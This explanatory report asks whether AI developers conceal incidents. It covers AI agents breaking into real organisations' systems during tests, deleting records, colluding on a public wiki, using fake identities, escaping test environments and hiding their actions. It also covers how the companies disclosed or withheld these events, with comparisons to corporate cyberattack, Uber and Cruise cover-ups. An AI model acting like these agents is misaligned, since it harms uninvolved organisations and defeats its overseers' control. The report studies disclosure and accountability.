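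Both could be right. Engineers may have stopped the agents in June without telling anyone senior, and officials may have discovered the episode later, while investigating Hugging Face. The late-May warning about the message board also failed to reach the people who needed it. If so, the silence in June resulted from a failure to escalate, and people with authority chose only the later silence.

Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI excluded the wiki from the METR and Redwood review. The terms did exclude it, since almost all the wiki activity came before the review's starting date of 26 June and the reviewers could not ask about wider patterns. But a review of the Hugging Face attack would probably have started in late June anyway, because agents first took control of the company server then. It is not clear that anyone chose the date to avoid the wiki.

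#### Why did OpenAI keep quiet about it?

If Reuters' sources are right, people with authority knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. Trade secrets are a poor explanation, because the agents had written their messages on a public website. Security concerns are not a much better explanation, since the activity had ended by early July.

OpenAI's explanation, that it had no clear standard, is plausible for an event that injured nobody and didn't look like a normal security breach. It is less convincing for August, because OpenAI had by then spent a month explaining how its agents had colluded on a message board, and the relevance of another one would have been hard to miss. Nolan also reports that Representative Pat Ryan said he and Representative Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

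Fear of liability fits the facts well. Four sources mentioned legal advisers, although OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an inquiry. Any record of what engineers knew could also help someone suing over Hugging Face. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, makes this point about candid incident reports in general. Fear of regulation also fits, since Congress is already asking questions.

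Concern for reputation could also explain the silence. A second case would have undermined the idea that the Hugging Face incident was a freak accident, and OpenAI was about to launch a new model, Astra. Reuters' sources described when the company kept quiet, but the story quotes none of them on why. Executives might have been protecting the company's image, or they might have been too busy with one crisis to start on another disclosure. Nolan writes that OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, which would be stronger evidence. However, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story describes only resistance to a wider investigation.

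Willison, a software developer, doubts that there was a cover-up, because hiding something makes no sense when the evidence is on dozens of public websites. His objection is fair, and it supports OpenAI's claim that it thought the episode unremarkable. But the evidence had been public since May, and nobody outside the company made the connection until late August, when the researchers went looking for stray agents. An OpenAI official might reasonably have guessed that nobody would notice.

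On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI was willing to tell a regulator in confidence but not the public, and the most likely reason for not telling the public is concern about publicity. If it arrived afterwards, it is no evidence of why OpenAI had kept quiet.

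Within days, the researchers found agent activity on at least 12 more websites, some of it before and some after the period they had first described, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) also mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. Wikimedia had investigated on its own, so OpenAI again did not control when the news came out.

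### Anthropic's incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest intrusion in April, during exercises that should have had no internet access. Anthropic identified all three intrusions on 24 July. It notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it had not managed to reach one of them when it published on 30 July.

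The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. If the company had not told them, they and the public might never have found out, so a developer that hid incidents whenever it could would have hidden these.

The timing weakens the evidence a little, because OpenAI had just admitted something worse. That made Anthropic's admission less shocking and made it likely that journalists and legislators would ask other developers the same question. Anthropic was in a similar position to the banks that followed Citibank in reporting bad loans. It also used the post to distinguish itself from OpenAI, pointing out that it had found its incidents through its own review, that its models had not needed a new software flaw to get online, and that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real. So disclosure may have helped Anthropic's reputation.

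#### A more flattering explanation, later withdrawn

In July, Anthropic called the intrusions "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that someone had set up the tests wrongly and the models had mistaken their targets for a simulation.

Twenty-two members of Congress led by Casar challenged this on 10 August. In their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they pointed out that the claim seemed to rest on the models' own written reasoning, which Anthropic had found in earlier research to be an unreliable guide to why models act. They asked whether the company had any other evidence.

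In September, Anthropic largely accepted the criticism. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also withdrew some of the credit it had given its newest model for stopping the attack. When researchers re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

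The September assessment also revealed that one of the models had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. The July post mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but no deletions. Anthropic may have learned of the deletions only later, or may have known about them and left them out.

Anthropic attributed the errors in its first version to haste, saying that it had wanted to disclose quickly and had analysed the transcripts only superficially. This is believable, since it published six days after discovering the incidents. But the errors made the company look better, which could support a suspicion that it was trying to play the incidents down. Against that suspicion, Anthropic later published a correction that made it look worse and included a transcript for outsiders to check.

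The same assessment disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases as severe. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR on broader terms than OpenAI's. METR would have eight weeks, which it and Anthropic could extend, and would receive transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Employees would be free to share confidential information with METR.

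#### What Anthropic did not answer

Anthropic replied to the members of Congress on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of their questions. Their most important question was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and how many of those events Anthropic had disclosed to anyone. They also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd activity before 23 July, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three intrusions.

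There was a fourth. Anthropic has not given the day it found this one, so it is unclear whether the company knew about it when it replied. The unanswered question about the past year is more troubling, because it concerns the incidents that no outsider could discover. Anthropic may not have kept such a count, or its lawyers may have objected to giving one to politicians who were asking about "potential negligence". It may also have disliked how the number would look. Casar's letters don't show which reason applies, and they come from a politician who was campaigning for tighter regulation.

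#### Visa forms, a police tip and missing filters

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents from its tests. According to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Anthropic made these disclosures while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad news could cost it money. That makes them better evidence of candour, although a company in that position also has legal reasons not to leave out bad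 news.

Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a more embarrassing incident in its risk report of 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not worked for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, so this was a near miss. The same fault had switched off the logging, so outsiders would have had almost no chance of discovering it. By the reasoning in the previous section, a company worried about its reputation would be expected to hide an event like this.

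Anthropic also redacted the whole account of one incident in the same report. It had asked one of its models, Mythos 5, to check a draft for omissions. The model objected that the incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic printed the objection but kept the account redacted. Trade secrets or security might justify removing details, but they are weaker reasons for removing everything. Still, Anthropic was not trying to hide that the incident happened, since it would then have deleted the objection too.

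### Meta and the UK's test

Meta has also disclosed that its AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local mentions this without giving dates or details, so readers can't judge how quickly Meta disclosed it or whether it did so voluntarily.

The agents that used fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's July test ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, at most five weeks later. The incident embarrassed the Institute as well as Anthropic, because the Institute ran the test and was responsible for controlling the agents. But the Institute is a government body with no customers or investors to lose, and publishing what models do is part of its job, so its disclosure is weak evidence of how a company would have behaved.

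### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

The table separates the time a developer took to notice each incident from the time it then took to tell others. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected parties told | Public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal breach | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff and board, April 2023 | July 2024 | New York Times |
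| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| DseWiki | 24 May–2 July | Between June and August; OpenAI has not said | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August or soon after | By September | September | Anthropic |
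| Visa applications | May and August | Unknown | By October | October | Anthropic |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |
| Missing bioweapon filters | May 2025–April 2026 | Probably April | No known victims | 14 August | Anthropic |
| UK test | July | Does not apply (the UK institute ran the test) | Unknown | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |

Anthropic's delays came mostly from slow detection. It took about three months to notice the April intrusion, then six days to publish it. The missing filters are an exception, because Anthropic reported them about four months after the problem ended. It may have been waiting for its next scheduled risk report, and by then it had also finished checking the conversations for misuse.

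How long OpenAI took to disclose incidents depends on when it is counted as having noticed them. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after discovering it, but eight weeks after a team had first seen agents using the message board. OpenAI stayed silent about DseWiki for about ten weeks if it knew by 22 June, or perhaps three if it found out in mid-August. The silence ended when someone else made the incident public.

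Slow detection can be deliberate, because a company can choose not to look. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular could have checked the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. But it had kept the transcripts, which a company trying to avoid learning about incidents would have had reason to delete. Once it had a reason to search them, it found the three intrusions within two days. Carelessness seems a better explanation than avoidance, though in either case the victims would not have known about the intrusions.

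### The cases nobody knows about

These incidents became public because a victim noticed them, an outsider investigated, or the company decided to disclose them. The list leaves out any that developers kept to themselves or never noticed.

Counting only publicly known incidents can make hiding look much rarer than it is. Suppose two developers each discover ten incidents. The first publishes eight. The second publishes none, but journalists uncover one of its incidents. The public then knows of nine incidents, of which one, or 11%, had been hidden. The developers actually hid 12 of the 20, or 60%.

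OpenAI may also look worse partly because people were watching it more closely. After the Hugging Face breach, people searched especially hard for OpenAI's agents, and Wikimedia's investigation concentrated on them. About half of the names that the agents used on DseWiki referred to OpenAI, which made them easier to identify. Another developer's agents might have left similar messages under less obvious names.

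There is some evidence of how much goes undisclosed. In May 2026, when only the 2023 breach among these cases was public, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information.

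Four competing developers showed an outside evaluator material that they had not shown the public. Companies that fear embarrassment more than scrutiny would probably do this, but confidentiality also protects trade secrets and limits what a hostile lawyer can use. Google took part but has no entry in the table. Its agents may have caused no comparable incidents, or Google may not have found or announced them.

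## Do companies in general hide bad news, and does hiding pay?

Cyberattacks on listed companies go back far enough that researchers can compare the attacks companies announced with those that came out some other way. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed an attack as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders found out or at the same time, and as withheld if the company had known for at least two days without saying so when an outsider revealed it. They could check this because many companies later gave the date they learned of the attack. In the remaining cases, an outsider revealed the attack and the company either replied that the damage was immaterial or ignored the reports.

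The table gives the averages. The price changes are relative to the whole stock market and start the day before investors heard the news.

| Group | Attacks | Severity (0–10) | Share price after 3 trading days | Share price after 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | 4.32 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld | 47 | 4.92 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Called immaterial | 86 | 3.08 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

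Investors barely reacted to the attacks that companies disclosed, but shares fell four to five times as far when a withheld attack came out. The larger fall may be a penalty for hiding, but managers also have the most reason to hide the worst attacks, which would have lowered share prices more however the news came out. The withheld attacks did score somewhat higher on severity. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, though only 32 of the attacks had an estimate.

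Amir and colleagues tried to separate the effect of withholding an attack from the effect of the attack's severity. After they allowed for the damage that companies had stated, share prices still fell about 2.3 percentage points further in the first few days when the attack had been withheld, which could reflect lost trust in the managers. They then compared companies under different state laws, since a strict law can push a company to disclose without making the attack any worse. The extra fall disappeared, and they concluded that withholding in itself did not lower share prices.

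That conclusion is fragile. Companies incorporated in the stricter states withheld six of 51 attacks (11.8%), compared with 19.0% elsewhere, so a few cases could change the result. Breach-notification laws also generally depend on where the customers live, not where the company is incorporated.

A bigger problem is that companies may also have been hiding some of the 86 attacks they called immaterial, all of which outsiders revealed. Amir and colleagues kept these out of the withheld group, largely on the companies' word, which left mainly serious cases in it. With all 86 included, the attacks revealed by outsiders would have an average severity of 3.7, lower than for the disclosed attacks. The average share-price fall over 30 trading days would be 0.6%, about the same as for disclosed attacks. Including all 86 goes too far, because many of these companies may not have known about the attack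 before the outsider did. But the evidence still supports the finding that some companies withheld serious attacks and their shares fell when the news came out, which is narrower than the claim that companies hide their worst attacks.

#### How much suspicion makes managers talk?

Amir and colleagues also estimated that investors must see a 40% chance that a company is hiding an attack before its managers will disclose one. In Dye's model, managers disclose an attack only if the news would lower the company's value by less than investors already mark it down for staying silent. That markdown, the cutoff for disclosure, equals the chance investors assign to a hidden attack times the average loss from hidden attacks. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cutoff, the cutoff is twice their average, or 2 × 0.72% = 1.44%. Dividing this by the average hidden loss of 3.56% gives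 40%.

In this model, managers disclose an attack only when investors already see a 40% chance that they are hiding one. Other assumptions gave figures from 20% to 69%, so the estimate is rough. But even 20% is probably more suspicion than an AI developer faces in an ordinary month.

The companies that withheld attacks also had fewer stock analysts following them, an average of 9.9 compared with 14.1 for those that disclosed. This fits the idea that companies stay silent when discovery is unlikely, but it doesn't explain what they feared. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that the true reason is "probably litigation", because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. The study's own data give this little support. High-tech companies, which the researchers assumed face a greater risk of lawsuits,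 accounted for 22% of the disclosed attacks and only 9% of the withheld ones. That may be because they are better at finding and fixing breaches.

A fall in the share price doesn't isolate reputational damage, because it also reflects expected legal bills. Managers may also hide bad news for personal gain. In later work on insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by managers while they were withholding news of cyberattacks. Managers traded less on this information when state law clearly required them to report the attacks.

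### What listed companies tell investors about AI incidents

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for AI incidents in the reports that US-listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies. They searched each company's filings from the following 12 months.

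The companies specifically identified four of the 307 incidents. For three more, they mentioned only a lawsuit or investigation that followed. A second researcher who checked the classifications disagreed about all three, so seven is an upper bound. For 278 incidents, the companies wrote only generally about the kind of technology or harm involved, and for 22 the search found nothing relevant.

Two of the incidents that companies identified were very expensive. Zillow took charges of about $304 million to close a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million cost from restructuring Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Companies identified none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors.

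The reason is probably the legal threshold for disclosure, called materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When a loss is uncertain, materiality depends on both its probability and its size. A 10% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit has an expected cost of $20 million, which matters much more to a company that earns $50 million a year than to one that earns $100 billion. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a shocking failure that was nonetheless unlikely to affect the profits of Google's owner, Alphabet.

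Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their result does not show that any company broke the law. It also isn't evidence of hiding, because all 307 incidents were already in a public database. The researchers did not search company blogs, where AI developers usually publish such news.

*Whose Risks Count?* finds a similar rate in a larger sample, where companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In 845 cases, a company had warned investors about the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. The company left the warning unchanged in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it made changes that added nothing about that risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. A company that describes a past event as something that "could" happen may mislead investors, even if they could have read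 about the event elsewhere.

#### The four-day rule for cyberattacks

A stricter rule has applied to cyberattacks since December 2023. A listed company must publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can let the company postpone the report if publishing it would endanger national security or public safety. Because the four days run from the decision rather than the discovery, a company that needs three weeks to assess an attack can still meet the deadline. The company is also still the first to judge whether an attack is material, and many of the companies that Amir and colleagues studied called an attack immaterial once an outsider had revealed it.

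No such rule exists for AI incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes one modelled on the cyber rule, with guidance on which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major service outages. The proposed rule alone would not have covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in 2026, because neither company was publicly traded at the time. Strauss and colleagues therefore also want to reverse 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting. The existing cyber rule would help little even with a listed developer, because it concerns threats to a company's own systems and data. If the developer's agent broke into another listed company, the duty to report would probably fall on the victim.

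### Uber's hidden breach

In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had stolen data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating the company's security after a breach in 2014. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The public learned of the theft a year later, after Dara Khosrowshahi had replaced Travis Kalanick as chief executive.

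In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

The trial showed that Sullivan knew about the breach and kept it secret on purpose, which is evidence of intent that studies of share prices lack. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, he told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out" and that people outside the security team were to be told the investigation did not exist.

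Sullivan's reasons are less clear. To convict him of obstruction, the jury had to find that he meant to obstruct the FTC, which points to fear of the regulator. It did not have to decide whether he also worried about bad press or lost customers. "Can't let this get out" is consistent with either motive. He also had a personal stake, since he was in charge of security and a second breach would have embarrassed him just after he had testified about it under oath. Even a criminal trial with internal messages and sworn witnesses did not separate concern for reputation from other motives.

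Hiding the breach was expensive for Uber, which agreed in 2018 to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. But the secret came out under a new chief executive, who could blame the old management and had less to lose by being candid. If Kalanick had stayed as chief executive, the secret might have lasted much longer. An AI developer's hidden incidents may also be most likely to come out when its leadership changes.

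### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Some hospitals have found that admitting errors is less expensive than they feared. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating medical errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Claims were typically resolved faster, and the hospitals' legal and compensation costs dropped.

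The Michigan study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in its later years, so the programme may have caused only part of the improvement. There was also a good argument that such programmes would backfire. Most patients injured by a medical error never sue, often because they don't know about the error. *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) simulated what would happen if hospitals told them, and concluded that claims and costs would probably rise.

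The predicted wave of lawsuits did not arrive in later studies from Massachusetts. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) followed a programme similar to Michigan's at four hospitals and found that only 5% of the events it handled led to a claim or lawsuit. When the hospitals owed compensation, the median payment was $75,000. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared the four hospitals with others that had no such programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none, but most other outcomes did not change significantly. The benefits were smaller and less consistent than in Michigan.

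These studies are evidence about fear of liability, but they provide little evidence about fear for reputation, because the hospitals told the patient and the family, not the newspapers. The hospitals also paid compensation, so the studies cannot show what an admission alone would achieve. For an AI developer, the closest parallel is contacting a business whose records its agent has deleted, explaining what happened and offering to pay for the damage. Doing so might prevent a lawsuit, but it would not show the developer how the public would react to an announcement.

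### Breaking your own bad news

Psychologists have tested public reactions more directly. They call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information before an opponent or a journalist can. The term comes from research on trials, where lawyers sometimes admit a weakness in their own case before the other side raises it.

Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing Thunder*, applied the idea to companies. Participants read about a corporate crisis that either the company or someone else had made public. They found the company more credible when it had broken the news itself, and those who found it more credible tended to see the crisis as less severe. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016), in *Is Old News No News?*, suggest one reason. They tracked readers' eye movements and found that people paid less attention to negative coverage of a crisis if the company had already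 disclosed it.

The advantage of disclosing bad news first has limits. When Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) told some mock jurors that a lawyer had admitted a weakness as a deliberate tactic, the benefit disappeared. A developer could lose the benefit in a similar way if it announces an incident while pointing out how much better it behaved than a rival. In an experiment by Arpan and Pompper (2003), journalists and journalism students found a spokesperson more credible for volunteering bad news but also became more interested in the story. Disclosing first may therefore produce kinder coverage, more coverage or both.

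These experiments compare a company that reveals a crisis with one whose crisis is revealed by someone else. A manager deciding whether to stay silent also has to consider that nobody may find out. Even if speaking first halves the damage, silence does less damage on average when the chance of discovery is below 50%. The experiments therefore give good reason to disclose an incident that a journalist is already investigating, but much weaker reason to disclose one recorded only in the company's own logs.

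### Where AI developers differ

A company that suffers a cyberattack is partly a victim and can blame the hackers. But when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, the damage comes from the developer's own product. Disclosing an incident may therefore hurt an AI developer's reputation more than it hurt the reputations of the companies Amir and colleagues studied, and so give the developer more reason to stay silent.

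The chance of discovery also differs between data breaches and AI incidents. Hackers sometimes boast about an attack or publish what they stole, and customers notice strange charges on their cards, while an AI near miss may leave no trace outside the company. But journalists, researchers and legislators watch the frontier developers closely, and some of those developers market themselves partly on safety. Such a company may gain more from disclosing an incident than a retailer would from disclosing the theft of its customer list, and may lose more if caught hiding one.

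AI incidents may also be more frequent than other corporate crises. The experiments on stealing thunder tested how people react to a single crisis, usually at a company they had no history with. A frontier developer that looks carefully for incidents may have something to report every month, and people may give it less credit for later admissions than for the first.

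## What happened when self-driving car companies had to report crashes?

Self-driving cars, like AI agents, can directly harm people who aren't using them. Since 2021, the US government has required companies that run them to report crashes, and California began collecting reports several years earlier. The companies' record therefore shows how developers of an AI product behave when the law requires them to report incidents.

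### The federal and Californian rules

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the agency had previously received few timely crash notices, and manufacturers differed in what they sent. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in certain conditions, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human must supervise.

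A company that operates an automated driving system must report a crash that causes injury or property damage if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software had just handed control to a human. For driver-assistance systems, companies must report only more serious crashes. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information.

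NHTSA's order at first gave companies one day to report a serious crash after learning of it. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, mentions speculation that the Trump administration would repeal the order in 2025. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report most crashes that cause less than $1,000 in damage.

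California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and, once a year, how often they had disengaged the system. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over, which left a lot to the company's judgement. For example, if a driver grabbed the wheel because a cyclist wobbled, the company could later run a simulation, conclude that the car would have handled the situation safely and leave the event out.

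Apple's reports show how much the definition of a disengagement mattered. For 2018 Apple reported one about every 1.1 miles, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported one about every 11,000 miles. Partway through that year Apple began counting only the disengagements it considered important, and for 2019 it reported one about every 118 miles. Its cars may have improved, but most of the hundredfold change probably came from the new definition. A company could also improve its figures by testing on empty roads or by discouraging its drivers from taking over, though discouraging them would have made testing more dangerous.

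The DMV replaced these rules on 28 April 2026, after proposing to drop the disengagement count. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*, the California DMV's announcement, says the new rules expand collision reporting and require companies to report the miles they drive. Companies must also report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Companies should find it harder to dispute reports of hard braking, because the car's sensors record it regardless of what the company thinks caused it.

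### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

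Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators.

The first news stories blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Executives had a video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and they spent the night trying to correct the coverage. One wrote that "we are under siege". Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying that Cruise's car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, which the team believed at the time.

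At 3:45 a.m., engineer Matt Wood told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By then Cruise had a 45-second video of the dragging from nine cameras. The company contacted reporters and officials throughout the day, as the table shows.

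| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed or said | Did they learn of the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, into the afternoon | A video that ended at the moment of impact, and the line that the car had stopped immediately | No |
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | The full video over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging | An adviser reportedly saw the car move again but didn't ask about it |
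| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that froze or stopped too early, with no mention of the dragging | Only after Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | The full video, according to most Cruise staff present; the DMV disputes this. No mention of the dragging | No |
| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call with no mention of the dragging. Cruise says it offered the video; the official denies it | No |
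| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times, over a good connection | Yes, because they saw it and asked |

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA that afternoon. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it for approval to three colleagues, including the deputy general counsel, who had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" that morning. In its ten-day update, Cruise said there was nothing new. It told NHTSA about the dragging in writing on 3 November, in a report that GM had urged it to make complete.

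The DMV asked for the full nine-camera video on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a longer video from six cameras that left out the clearest views of the dragging. They objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had been candid.

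### Why Cruise left the dragging out

There is unusually direct evidence of why Cruise didn't tell the press more. Senior leaders considered correcting their original statement on the morning of 3 October and decided against it. One participant told Quinn Emanuel that they feared losing credibility if they edited it. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". An employee summarised the leaders' position as not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner".

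Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, also wanted to avoid showing the woman's injuries. That is a decent reason to cut a video, but it doesn't explain why staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after senior communications staff knew this was false. Internal messages show that people with authority knew the truth and withheld it because of how it would look in the press. No such messages have become public about OpenAI's silence over the German wiki.

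Cruise's motive in dealing with regulators is less clear. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Staff had planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Hiding the dragging from the DMV would also have made little sense when Cruise was sending NHTSA the video and showing it to the city.

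Cruise's staff had prepared an answer about the dragging before they met NHTSA, but kept quiet when the video failed and nobody asked. Two people told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". This evidence is second-hand, but it fits with Cruise's later failure to inform the DMV. The staff seem to have hoped that officials wouldn't notice, even if they hadn't planned to deceive them.

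Fear of regulators and fear for reputation also overlapped. When NHTSA was about to open an investigation in mid-October, Cruise complained in its talking points that such investigations are "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". A public investigation can damage a company's image before the regulator imposes any penalty, so a company worried only about its image may also withhold information from the regulator.

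Later events make Quinn Emanuel's conclusion look generous. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Companies sometimes accept such agreements to end a case, but Cruise admitted to more than poor judgement.

Staying silent was also unlikely to protect Cruise's reputation. On the morning after the crash, an engineer pointed out that outsiders could work out that the car had moved by comparing two videos, one of which was already on social media. When discovery is that likely, the rule in the second section favours disclosure even for a company that cares only about its reputation. Cruise's leaders were probably thinking about the next day's headlines instead.

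#### What it cost

Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. The Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million, and the company's agreement with prosecutors included a $500,000 fine, bringing the total to about $2.1 million.

The other losses were far larger. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to fix their software. Vogt resigned, the company cut 24% of its staff, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM blamed growing competition and the expense of expanding, so the business might have failed anyway. Still, losing regulators' trust can hurt a company that needs their permission to operate much more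 than a fine does.

### How the dragging came to light

The one-day deadline made Cruise contact NHTSA the next morning and submit a written account that afternoon. The account was incomplete because Cruise filed it before telling the paralegal what its engineers knew. But it recorded what Cruise told the government when more than 100 employees had information about the dragging. Without that record, prosecutors would have had to rely on people's memories of a video call.

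The order also required reports to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". That wording made it hard to defend the view of some Cruise staff that they only had to describe the collision itself. California's rules left a bigger gap, because the DMV had stricter reporting rules for test cars than for cars already in service. Cruise concluded that it didn't have to file the state's collision form, which asks for a description of the crash, because the form applied to cars with a testing permit and this one had a permit to carry the public. Cruise therefore filed only an insurance form with the DMV for the worst crash in its history.

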